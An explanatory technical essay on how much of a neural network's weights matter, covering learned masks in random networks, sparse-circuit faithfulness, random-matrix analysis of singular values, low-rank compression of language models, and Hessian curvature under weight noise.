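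They then left the weights at their random values and trained the mask itself. They gave each weight a probability of being kept and adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) improved on this by giving each weight a score and using only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Training also updates the scores of dropped weights, so a weight can return if it would have pushed the output in a useful direction. The table compares the best masks with ordinary training, for networks whose weights have random signs and one fixed size per layer.

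| Network | Task | Random weights, learned mask | Trained weights, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Conv-2 | CIFAR-10 | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| Conv-4 | CIFAR-10 | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Conv-6 | CIFAR-10 | 76.5% | 78.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 73.3% | 78.1% |

The Wide ResNet-50 mask keeps 20.6 million of 69 million weights and matches the accuracy of a fully trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million. Accuracy falls to 68% with ordinary random weights, which vary in size. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) applied the method to translation in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, using different masks on a single random layer to make the system's successive layers. With pretrained word embeddings, the system reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one translation benchmark and 92% of a larger one's on another.

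The masked weights never change, so everything these networks learn about their tasks, apart from the borrowed embeddings, is in the masks. There are about 2 to the power of 61 million ways to keep 30% of 69 million weights, so a mask can store about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes. Ramanujan and colleagues found that masks work best when they keep between 30% and 70% of the weights, and they point out that the number of possible masks is greatest near 50%.

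### Why a large random network contains every smaller one

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, prove that this is no accident. Their argument starts with a single weight. Suppose the target function is 0.38x, and the random network offers six weights that all feed the same output:

0.83, −0.62, 0.17, −0.33, 0.54, −0.91

With all six weights in place, the network computes −0.32x, which has the wrong sign. Keeping only the best single weight, 0.54, leaves an error of 0.16. But a mask that keeps 0.83, 0.17 and −0.62, which sum to 0.38, gives the target function exactly.

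Six numbers have only 64 subsets, but each extra number doubles the count, so the subset sums soon lie very close together. Finding a single random number between −1 and 1 that is within 0.001 of a target takes about 1,000 draws on average. With 15 such numbers there are 32,768 subsets, and on average about 16 of them have sums within 0.001 of 0.38. In general, the number of weights needed to get within ε of a target is proportional to log(1/ε) if the mask can keep several weights and add them, but to 1/ε if it can keep only one.

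Pensia and colleagues extend this to whole networks using the identity wx = ReLU(wx) − ReLU(−wx), which lets them build each target weight from a small group of random ReLU units. Each target layer therefore requires two random layers. Their result covers every fully connected ReLU network of width d and depth l whose weight matrices never lengthen their inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random network of depth 2l and width proportional to d·log(dl/min(ε, δ)) contains approximations of all these networks, each with error at most ε on every input of length 1 or less. An earlier proof by Malach and colleagues needed a width that grew with d⁵l²/ε². The logarithmic factor is close to the best possible, because Pensia and colleagues also show that some two-layer targets require a random network of width at least d·log(1/ε), up to a constant factor.

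This is called the strong lottery ticket hypothesis because the subnetwork needs no training. The theorem guarantees that a good mask exists, but finding the best one is NP-hard in general, and practical search methods are not guaranteed to find a good one.

A large enough random network contains approximations of all these targets at once, including a subnetwork that recognises cats and another that gives the opposite answer every time. Yet the random network was not recognising cats before someone chose the mask. So when a search over masks finds a subnetwork that performs a task, its performance alone is not evidence that the original network used those weights to perform the task. The theorem does not strictly apply to trained networks, because they aren't random, but a search over a trained network has a similarly enormous number of subsets to choose from. The risk of a misleading result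 is greatest when the task is simple and the network is large, because the theorem requires the random network to be larger than the target.

More than one mask can succeed. In the example with six weights, 0.54 + 0.17 − 0.33 is also exactly 0.38, and this subset shares only one weight with the other. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong circuit non-uniqueness" for cases where two masks barely overlap but both preserve a language model's accuracy on a task. In such cases, there is no reason to treat one mask rather than the other as the mechanism.

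### Circuits found by searching for masks

Interpretability researchers often use learned masks to find circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. In ordinary dense networks, these circuits tend to be large and tangled. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) therefore trained transformers with mostly zero weights by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. An advantage of such models, according to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, is that they are sure to have no interference weights.

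Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task they learned a mask over nodes, which are neurons, attention channels, and places where a layer reads from or writes to the model's running total. They replaced the removed nodes with their average values and looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right token. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss.

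The clearest circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark, and has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in an early layer detect the opening quotation mark and its kind. A later attention head finds the mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which this task uses 9. The other 32 may be used for other kinds of code, so they are not necessarily noise.

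Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, and they had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. So their results do not show that 99.9% of an ordinary model's weights are dispensable. The sparse models also store information in the positions of their zeros. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, specifying which ones are nonzero takes about 11 bits for each weight kept.

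Drori, a researcher on the Anthropic Fellows Program, asked whether these circuits reflect what the models actually do. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, he trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, but the advantage was weaker on a third. The circuits also looked easy to understand, but he found four problems with them.

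The most striking result involves a nonsensical task. In the ordinary version, the model should continue "when rita went to the woods," with "she", and use "he" for a male name. Drori changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task needed only about 10, so the result of the search depends at least partly on what the model has learned. But 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and training would not have rewarded the model for learning this task.

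Some circuits also did real tasks by a different mechanism from the original model's. In one, an attention head attends mainly to the name in the original model but equally to every word in the pruned model. The pruned model can still do the task because the search kept only channels that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. In another circuit, a node separates questions from statements, but the same node does not do this in the original model.

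Drori's fourth test checked whether the circuits behave like the original model on new inputs. The task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person. During the mask search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those runs used this second rule and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it could not have been using that rule.

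Learned masks are not always this unstable. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports highly consistent results over five seeds for a name-completion task in Llama-3.2-1B. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which looks for circuits in a vision transformer, two runs with the same setup differed in roughly 3% of their decisions on which nodes to keep. Agreement between runs suggests that the search is reliable, though it could still be making the same mistake each time.

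### Replies and better tests

Drori criticises the mask search and says his criticism has little bearing on sparse training itself. He also replaced removed nodes with zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages. He chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later thought averages might have been more faithful, although the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 more nodes. One commenter on his post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite, but called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp".

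Gao and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They acknowledge that replacing nodes with averages is an imperfect test, and that their circuits would do much worse if the replacements were values drawn at random from ordinary text. But they argue that the test is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because unnatural values should harm performance far more often than help it. This argument is reasonable for a mask chosen in advance, but much less convincing for one that a search has chosen for its performance, because the search can pick out the rare cases in which unnatural values help.

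Their better evidence comes from the full model. One circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. A mask that had built its function out of noise would be unlikely to predict a mistake in the full model. They also showed that deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damages its performance on the task. Drori ran a related check on his own circuits, which turned out to omit many of the nodes whose removal did the most damage. He doubts that the check is fair, since some of those nodes may only keep later signals in their normal range.

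Another commenter objected that although searching through enough scrap metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, the screw's shape still tells us something about its purpose. The objection is right that success on random networks doesn't make every mask on a trained network meaningless. But it assumes that someone made the screw for that purpose, which is what a mask search leaves uncertain. Other methods avoid the search. The Transformer Circuits Thread study of a tiny language model scores each connection by its measured effect in the trained model, and *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests whether individual weights make sense across the full training distribution instead of on one task.

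Part of the problem in Drori's circuits comes from normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. Pruning weakens the signals, so normalisation amplifies whatever is left, and a few nodes can have a much larger effect than they did originally. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits had to be much larger. On the sentences with two people, the circuits then behaved more like the full model in one network but less like it in another, so fixing the scaling does not completely solve the problem.

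A commenter who works on parameter decomposition reported the same trouble there and proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary restores whichever combination of deleted parts does the most damage. This is meant to expose cases where a search has deleted parts that matter but whose removal happens to cancel out in the way the task requires. In the example with six weights, the mask that keeps 0.83, 0.17 and −0.62 gives exactly 0.38, but restoring the supposedly irrelevant 0.54 changes the result to 0.92. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues similarly require the output to survive every combination of removals. The adversary needs limits, because it can break even a faithful circuit by tuning random noise to a particular input. The commenter's group therefore makes it choose one set of deletions for a whole batch of inputs.

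## Singular values and the random part of weight matrices

The tests so far removed single weights or whole units. Another test splits each weight matrix into simple parts of different strengths and removes the weakest. Mathematicians know how strong these parts would be in a random matrix, so researchers can compare a trained matrix with noise without running the network.

### What truncation removes

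A singular value decomposition writes a matrix W as a sum:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

In each part, v is an input direction, u is an output direction, and s is the singular value, or strength. An input along v₁ comes out along u₁, multiplied by s₁. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The matrix's rank is the number of parts with nonzero strength. Truncation keeps the r strongest parts and drops the rest.

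The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) multiplies the input (1, 1) by 4 and the input (1, −1) by 2, so its singular values are 4 and 2. Dropping the part with singular value 2 leaves a matrix in which every entry is 2. This new matrix turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), even though none of its entries is zero. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other rank-one matrix is closer to the original, as measured by the sum of the squared changes to the entries. That sum equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values, which here is 2² = 4.

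Halving the rank of a full-rank matrix removes less than half of its parameters. An m×n matrix of rank r is the product of an m×r matrix and an r×n matrix, which together hold r(m+n) numbers. The coordinates between the two factors can be chosen freely, as with the matrices W_V and W_O of an attention head, so r² of those numbers are redundant and r(m+n−r) degrees of freedom remain. The truncated matrix in the example keeps three out of four degrees of freedom, as does any square matrix at half rank.

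| Singular values kept (square matrix) | Degrees of freedom left | Numbers stored, as two factors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 45% | 70% | 90% |
| 30% | 51% | 60% |
| 10% | 19% | 20% |

Storing an m×n matrix as two factors of rank r saves space only if r is below mn/(m+n). For a 768×3072 matrix, that means keeping at most 614 of the 768 singular values. Compression papers usually report the percentage of parameters left, so a model with 90% of its parameters left may have lost more than half of the singular values in its square matrices.

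### The singular values of pure noise

In 1967 Marchenko and Pastur worked out the singular values of a large random matrix. Suppose it has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and independent entries that average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. Then nearly all its singular values lie between

σ√n(1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n(1 + √(m/n))

This range is the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. For a 768×3072 matrix with σ = 0.02, σ√n is about 1.11 and √(m/n) is 0.5, so the bulk runs from about 0.55 to 1.66. For a 768×768 matrix with the same σ, it runs from 0 to 1.11.

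Before training, a weight matrix matches this prediction closely. After training, some singular values usually stand above the bulk. Treating everything inside the bulk as noise would give a noise fraction from the weights alone, with no need to choose data or a tolerance. Whether that fraction measures functionally irrelevant noise depends on how much learned structure the bulk can contain and whether the network uses the random part.

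### Signals hidden in the bulk

Researchers often model a trained matrix as a signal plus noise, W = S + N, where S consists of a few learned parts and N is random and independent of S. The noise inflates the strong signals, changes their directions and hides the weak ones. For a square matrix scaled so that the bulk ends at 2, a signal of strength θ above 1 appears as a singular value of θ + 1/θ. The squared overlap between the signal's true direction and the direction the decomposition finds is 1 − 1/θ², with 1 being a perfect match.

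| True strength of the signal | Appears at | Squared overlap | Share of the signal left after truncating at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 99% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 94% |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 80% |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 | 32% |
| 1 or less | inside the bulk | 0 | 0% |

A signal of strength 1 or less is undetectable, because the largest singular value stays at 2 and its directions are unrelated to the signal. A signal just above this limit still loses about two thirds of its strength when the matrix is truncated, because most of it lies in the part that looks like noise. These formulas are exact only for infinitely large matrices, but *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) found that they predicted the overlaps to within about 0.001 for simulated matrices of only 100×200.

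An undetectable signal can still matter a great deal to the network. For the 768×3072 matrix above, the limit is σ√n(m/n)^¼, or about 0.78, so training could add a part of strength 0.75 without any visible effect on the singular values. This would shift a typical weight by about 0.0005, which is 2.4% of the spread of the random weights. But an input of length 1 along that part's input direction would produce an output of 0.75 along its output direction, nearly 40 times the noise's contribution of about 0.02. The detectability limit applies to someone who has only the matrix and doesn't know which direction to check, but training adjusts the later layers to use the right one.

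### Cutting at the edge of the bulk

Early experiments on image classifiers suggested that the bulk was noise. In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) tested whether the singular vectors of trained networks looked random. In the first hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, only the 14.3% of vectors with the largest singular values were clearly non-random. In a convolutional layer of a different classifier, they could remove about 90% of the singular values before training accuracy dropped sharply.

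They then trained the same classifier on random labels, which it could only memorise. This time, training accuracy dropped sharply after they removed about 30% of the layer's singular values. The network had stored much of what it memorised in parts with intermediate singular values, even though the directions of those parts passed the test for randomness.

Removing that information sometimes improves test accuracy. When Staats and colleagues removed about 90% of the singular values from a network trained with 40% of its labels shuffled, the network lost many of its memorised errors and its test accuracy rose by up to 2.5%. When they also shrank the large singular values to undo the inflation from noise, the best improvement was 6%. Filtering did not help networks that had trained long after fitting every training label, and they think this is because information and noise had mixed throughout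 the matrix. It also did not improve the test accuracy of VGG-19, a much larger classifier trained on ImageNet.

The number of singular values above the bulk depends on the task. Nishikawa and colleagues counted 20 out of 512 in one layer of a network trained on handwritten digits, and 95 out of 512 in the same layer after training it on CIFAR-10 instead. When they removed all the singular values inside the bulk from a digit classifier, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.2%, more than tripling the error rate.

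Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023) got more dramatic results in *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*. They removed some of the singular values below the upper edge every seven passes through the training data, and let the network train in between. This reduced the number of parameters in their digit classifiers by 43 to 49% and raised accuracy from between 70 and 85% to about 98.5%. The accuracy gain was so large mainly because the unpruned networks trained unusually badly. Ordinary networks of this kind easily get above 97% on handwritten digits. Berlyand and colleagues still kept some of the small singular values, because removing all of them could leave the network unable to learn.

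The method failed on a larger model. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks*, Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2025) studied a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, with 86.5 million weights. On average, 88.55% of the singular values in its matrices were below the upper edge of the bulk, so the simple rule would class them as noise. But removing small singular values "significantly degraded" the model's performance, so they deleted small individual entries instead. This removed about 30% of the weights and lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. The 88.55% figure is also uncertain, because the Marchenko–Pastur curve fitted some layers with an error of 1% and others with an error of over 50%.

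A theorem in the same paper helps to explain the failure. It applies to networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If a matrix contains noise that is independent of everything else, the noise tends to average out and barely affects the network's outputs, but it still adds to the penalty. Removing it would lower the total loss, so a network at a minimum cannot contain any. The proof assumes very wide layers and a small, fixed number of learned parts, each strong enough to detect. Real networks may not meet those conditions, and training often stops before the minimum. But if the theorem applies, whatever remains in the bulk at the end of training is not independent noise.

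### Random layers that the network needs

The signal-plus-noise model's weakest point is its assumption of independence, because the layers of a network train together. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tested this assumption with networks whose random parts they knew in advance.

They began with lazy training, in which the weights end up very close to their random starting values. They multiplied the network's final scores by 15, so that tiny changes in the weights had large effects, and adjusted the loss to match. The lazy network reached 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53% for an ordinary one. They then removed the smallest 20% of the singular values in three layers, which barely affected the ordinary network but significantly lowered the lazy network's accuracy. The lazy network stayed more fragile until they had removed about 90% of the singular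 values, at which point both networks' accuracy was close to chance.

In their other experiment, which gives even clearer evidence, they froze the first two layers of a network at their random starting values and trained only the rest. This network reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when every layer was trained. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of both networks, smallest first, until the rest added up to 20% of the original sum. The fully trained network still had 50% accuracy, but the network with frozen layers fell to the level of guessing.

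The frozen layers contained no learned signal, so the signal-plus-noise model would class all their weights as noise. The network still depended on them, as the digit classifier of Zhang, Bengio and Singer did, because the later layers had trained on the particular outputs that those random weights produced. Truncation also damages a random layer more than an ordinary trained one, because a random layer spreads information fairly evenly over its directions, while a trained layer concentrates it in a few strong ones. These networks were small and modestly accurate, but they show that a matrix can match the Marchenko–Pastur law perfectly and still be essential.

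### The smallest singular values in language models

In language models, how closely the singular values follow the law depends on the type of matrix. Staats and colleagues examined BERT (an early language model from Google), Pythia-410M (an open research model) and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three, the matrices that compute attention queries had many singular values above the bulk, while the singular values of the attention output matrices stayed much closer to it.

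They checked whether the outliers were related to the data by comparing each matrix's input directions with the directions in which its actual inputs vary most. Outside the bulk, the two often matched well. In one MLP matrix of BERT, the overlap was above 0.5, whereas two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.04. Inside the bulk, the overlap was much lower. Surprisingly, some MLP matrices also had outliers below the bulk, and these matched the data too.

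A very small singular value can be a sign of learning, depending on the shape of the matrix. In a square random matrix, the bulk reaches down to zero, so small singular values are normal. In a random 768×3072 matrix with σ = 0.02, the bulk stops at 0.55, so a singular value of 0.2 is unlikely to occur by chance. Training must have shrunk that direction relative to the others. In Pythia, these small outliers came to match the data only in the later stages of training, whereas the largest singular values began to do so within the first 1,000 updates.

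To find out whether Pythia needs these parts, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They removed one group at a time from every matrix of one type and measured the rise in perplexity on a collection of books. Removing the largest tenth always did the most damage. For the query, key and value matrices of attention, removing smaller singular values did steadily less damage. The attention output matrices were less sensitive overall. But in the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth, which truncation would remove first, did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle.

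A small singular value can matter because the size of the output also depends on the input. An input of size 10 in a direction with singular value 0.2 produces an output of size 2, which is larger than the 1.5 produced by an input of size 1 in a direction with singular value 1.5.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues also argue that small singular values become more important when a model is fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower task. They fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions about short texts. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from all its matrices before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the error bars of the intact model's, but when they did so after fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply. Removing the largest tenth ruined accuracy whether they did it before or after fine-tuning.

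They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values, and that truncating a model after alignment training, which teaches it to behave as its developers intend, might erase that training. The experiment doesn't establish this, because fine-tuning can repair the damage only when the small singular values are removed first. The pruning results showed that such repair can make a large difference. Small singular values also mattered in Pythia's MLP matrices without any fine-tuning. A cleaner test would also measure how much the removal harms BERT before fine-tuning.

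Fine-tuning can be studied more directly by decomposing the change it makes to the weights. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, subtracted the original weights of two small language models from their fine-tuned weights and applied the signal-plus-noise model to the difference. For a square matrix, they set the cutoff at 2.309, slightly above the edge of the bulk at 2. A signal observed at the cutoff has a true strength of about 1.73, and the benefit of keeping it equals the error from the noise that comes with it.

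Fine-tuning often damages abilities unrelated to the new task. Across 14 combinations of model and task, removing the bulk of the weight change reversed about 81% of this damage on average and kept 97% of the accuracy on the new task. So the bulk had little to do with the new task, but it was not functionally irrelevant, because it had been harming other abilities. Some of its effects were also helpful. Fine-tuning had improved some unrelated abilities, and removing the bulk lost about 27% of that improvement.

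### Truncation that improves answers

Truncating one of the model's own weight matrices can also improve some results. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER) in *The Truth is in There*. LASER tries different matrices, layers and ranks, and keeps the single truncation that works best on a fifth of a test's questions. The researchers then measured the truncated model's accuracy on the other four fifths.

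In GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights, the best truncation raised accuracy on CounterFact, a set of factual questions, from 13.1% to 24.0%. Truncating several layers raised it to 29.2%. The gains came mostly from truncating MLP matrices in later layers, while truncating MLP matrices in early layers did harm. Many matrices could lose well over 90% of their singular values before accuracy on these questions dropped.

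Results on other tests were uneven. LLaMA-2-7B improved from 44.8% to 63.4% on reasoning questions about what people know and believe, but GPT-J's accuracy on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, went from 19.6% to 19.5%. On a test of inferring gender from a short biography, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5% while its loss got worse, from 3.86 to 4.20 nats. Truncation can evidently make the model rank the right answer first more often without improving its probabilities overall.

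It also makes the model slightly worse at ordinary text. GPT-J's perplexity on its own training data rose from 4.8 to as much as 5.0, raising its loss by up to about 0.04 nats. That is a noticeable increase from changing one of the model's roughly 160 matrices.

The removed parts did affect the model's answers. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weaker parts of the matrix, GPT-J answered with common words such as "of", or with a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language when asked for someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the strong and weak parts support conflicting answers, and that combining them produces a bland compromise. The questions that benefited from the removal were mostly about facts that are rare in the training data.

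Another explanation, from Staats and colleagues, is that alignment training can make a model worse at some tasks and that removing small singular values undoes this. That may be true of some models, but it can't explain the result for GPT-J, which had only ordinary pretraining. Whatever the reason, the parts LASER removes affect the model's answers, and removing some of them improves scores on some tests, so the results are weak evidence that those parts do nothing.

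### Low-rank activations and high-rank weights

Truncating the weights directly is a poor way to compress a language model, because most of its matrices have no sharp drop in their singular values. The activations, which are the lists of numbers that pass between the matrices, are more concentrated in a few directions. Yu and Wu (2023) make this point in *Compressing Transformers: Features Are Low-Rank, but Weights Are Not!* They approximated each layer's outputs instead of its weights, and removed 33% of the parameters of an image classifier with a 0.23% loss of accuracy. *Lillama* (2024) and *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) report the same contrast in language models.

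The small matrix from the start of this section shows how the two can differ. Suppose its inputs have a typical size of 10 along (1, −1) and only 1 along (1, 1). Multiplying by the singular values, 2 and 4, gives outputs of size 20 and 4, so the part with the smaller singular value produces most of the output. Ordinary truncation would keep the part with singular value 4 and lose the output of size 20. A method that accounts for the inputs would keep the other part, with a squared error 25 times smaller.

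Modern compression methods therefore multiply the matrix by the square root of the inputs' covariance matrix before decomposing it, so that heavily used directions get larger singular values. They then truncate the decomposition and undo the scaling. Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, also rescale the output side according to how strongly the loss responds to each output direction, which brings the method closer to sorting directions by curvature.

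The table shows their best results without retraining, measured by the rise in loss in nats. In each cell, the left number is for Wikipedia text, which they also used to estimate the covariances, and the right number is for C4. The percentages refer to the numbers stored for the matrices inside the model's layers.

| Parameters kept | Llama 3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.03 |
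| 80% | 0.27 / 0.58 | 0.12 / 0.32 | 0.06 / 0.14 |
| 70% | 0.56 / 1.27 | 0.33 / 0.77 | 0.18 / 0.59 |
| 60% | 0.96 / 1.91 | 0.68 / 1.47 | 0.44 / 1.25 |

If the loss on Wikipedia text is allowed to rise by about 0.25 nats, truncation can remove roughly 20 to 30% of the parameters, depending on the model. Deleting individual weights removed half of LLaMA-2-7B for the same rise in loss. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but truncation seems to remove less. The loss on C4 rises at least twice as much in almost every case, which means many of the directions these methods discard are unimportant for Wikipedia but useful for other text. Llama 3-8B's average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests falls from 63.3% to 61.8% when keeping 90% of its parameters, and to 44.2% when keeping 60%. Guessing would give about 33%.

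The results depend heavily on how many singular values each matrix loses. Factoring every matrix in Llama 3-8B into a low-rank form with 90% as many parameters means dropping 55% of the singular values in its square attention matrices and about 30% in its MLP matrices. This raises the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.32 nats, compared with 0.06 when Thoma and colleagues choose a different cut for each matrix.

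Even after stretching, the singular values are not a good guide to how much to cut each matrix, because the same loss of singular values can have very different effects in different matrices. When Llama 3-8B was compressed to 60% of its parameters, cutting every matrix equally gave a perplexity of 34.0. Choosing the cuts to lose as little as possible of the squared singular values raised it to 65.7. Thoma and colleagues then compressed each matrix severely on its own, measured the KL divergence in the model's predictions, and used that to set the scale for that matrix. This brought perplexity down to 27.6. A further correction, which protects early layers because their errors grow through the network, reduced it to 16.1.

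As with pruning, better methods keep increasing the share of parameters that can be removed. With 70% of Llama 3-8B's parameters left, an older method called ASVD gives a perplexity of about 11,000 on Wikipedia text, while the best method in the same comparison gives 10.7. *AA-SVD* (2026) reports that SVD-LLM, a widely used method, collapses on two LLaMA-3 models with 60% of their parameters left, while the paper's own method keeps them working.

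In some transformers, most of the rank of the weight matrices is removable because of the data the models process. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) studies models that forecast sequences of numbers, such as sales or temperatures. Their inputs occupy few directions, and the paper proves that this lets attention matrices have low rank. Compressing one such model, Chronos, cut its memory use by 81.4% with no loss of accuracy. The paper also shows that text and image inputs spread over many more directions, so the attention matrices of models that process them are harder to compress this way.

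## Adding noise to weights and counting flat directions

Pruning and truncation make large changes to chosen parts of a network. Another test adds a small random number to every weight at once and measures how much the loss rises. Each number is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the loss barely changes, that does not necessarily mean that many of the weights do nothing.

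The loss formula behind Optimal Brain Damage predicts the result. The slope term averages to zero, because the noise goes uphill as often as downhill. The interactions between weights also average to zero, because each weight's noise is independent. Only the curvatures of the individual weights remain:

average rise in loss ≈ ½σ² (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + H₃₃ + …)

The sum in brackets is the trace of the Hessian. Doubling σ quadruples the rise, as long as the noise is small enough for the quadratic formula to hold.

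### Tolerating noise without having spare weights

The trace is a single number, so it can't show how the curvature is distributed. The table compares two hypothetical networks with 1,000 weights each. Every weight equals 1, and the loss is exactly quadratic, with no interactions between weights.

| | Even network | Lopsided network |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 0.01 in every weight | 10 in one weight, 0 in the other 999 |
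| Trace | 10 | 10 |
| Average rise in loss from noise with σ = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Spread of that rise between random draws | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| Rise in loss after deleting all but the steepest weight | 5.0 | 0 |
| Share of weights removable at a tolerance of 0.05 | 1% | 99.9% |

Both networks tolerate noise equally well on average, but almost every weight is removable in one and almost none in the other. Deleting a weight changes it by its full size, while the noise in this example changes it by about a tenth of that, so deletion does 100 times as much damage. Repeating the noise test many times would distinguish the two networks, because the results vary more from draw to draw in the network with a few steep directions.

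Noise tolerance also depends on how a network's weights are scaled. Suppose a network computes f(x) = abx for inputs of 1 and −1, and the loss is half the mean squared change in the output. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same function. But the trace of the Hessian is a² + b², which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second, so the same small noise raises the loss about 50 times as much in the second.

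Relative noise, which is proportional to the size of each weight, avoids this problem. The average rise in loss is then σ² times the sum of all the weights' Optimal Brain Damage scores, ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ². In the example, that sum is 1 for both settings. The test still gives only the total, so it can't identify the weights with low scores.

### Measured curvatures

The curvature of a single weight can be misleading because weights interact, so researchers rotate the coordinates until the interactions disappear. Each new axis is a mixture of weights called an eigenvector of the Hessian, and the curvature along it is an eigenvalue. The full list of eigenvalues, called the spectrum, adds up to the same trace as before. The Hessian of a large network is too big to store, but multiplying it by a list of numbers takes only about as much computation as a few gradient calculations. The Lanczos method estimates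 the spectrum from a series of these multiplications.

In trained networks, most eigenvalues of the Hessian are close to zero and a few are far larger. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) traces this finding to experiments from 2017 and 2018, and notes that the gradients lie mostly along the few steep directions. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, explains the pattern by treating a real network as a slightly altered version of a highly symmetric one. In the symmetric version, many eigenvalues must be equal and many must be zero. Breaking the symmetry separates these eigenvalues into the observed clusters and outliers.

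*Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports Hessian eigenvalues for a classifier with ten classes. Eight stand out, ranging from 20.5 to 828.6. The median of the remaining bulk is 0.0134, about 62,000 times smaller than the largest eigenvalue overall. Theory predicts nine large eigenvalues, one fewer than the number of classes, because these directions correspond to contrasts between classes.

Along a direction with curvature h, the loss rises by ε at a distance of √(2ε/h). With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, the classifier's weights can move by only 0.005 in the steepest direction but by 1.2 in the median direction, if the quadratic formula holds that far. *HessFormer* (2025), which develops software for calculating curvature spectra in large language models, describes clusters of near-zero eigenvalues as "flat directions and compression opportunities".

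The opportunity may be smaller than it looks, because many slight curvatures can add up. A million directions with a curvature of 0.0134 would add 13,400 to the trace, about twice the most that the eight outliers could contribute. Moving along all of those directions at once might therefore do harm, even though moving along any one of them would not. And since each direction is a mixture of weights, a flat direction doesn't necessarily mean that any single weight can be set to zero.

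Flat directions can be counted exactly in some simple networks. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) studies networks of matrices with no nonlinear functions between them. If such a network has 100 inputs, 100 outputs and matrices of rank 10, the formulas for the main part of its Hessian give 100 large eigenvalues, 1,800 smaller ones and 8,100 zeros. The ratio of the large eigenvalues to the smaller ones is roughly the number of layers, so depth can produce a gap in the spectrum regardless of the data.

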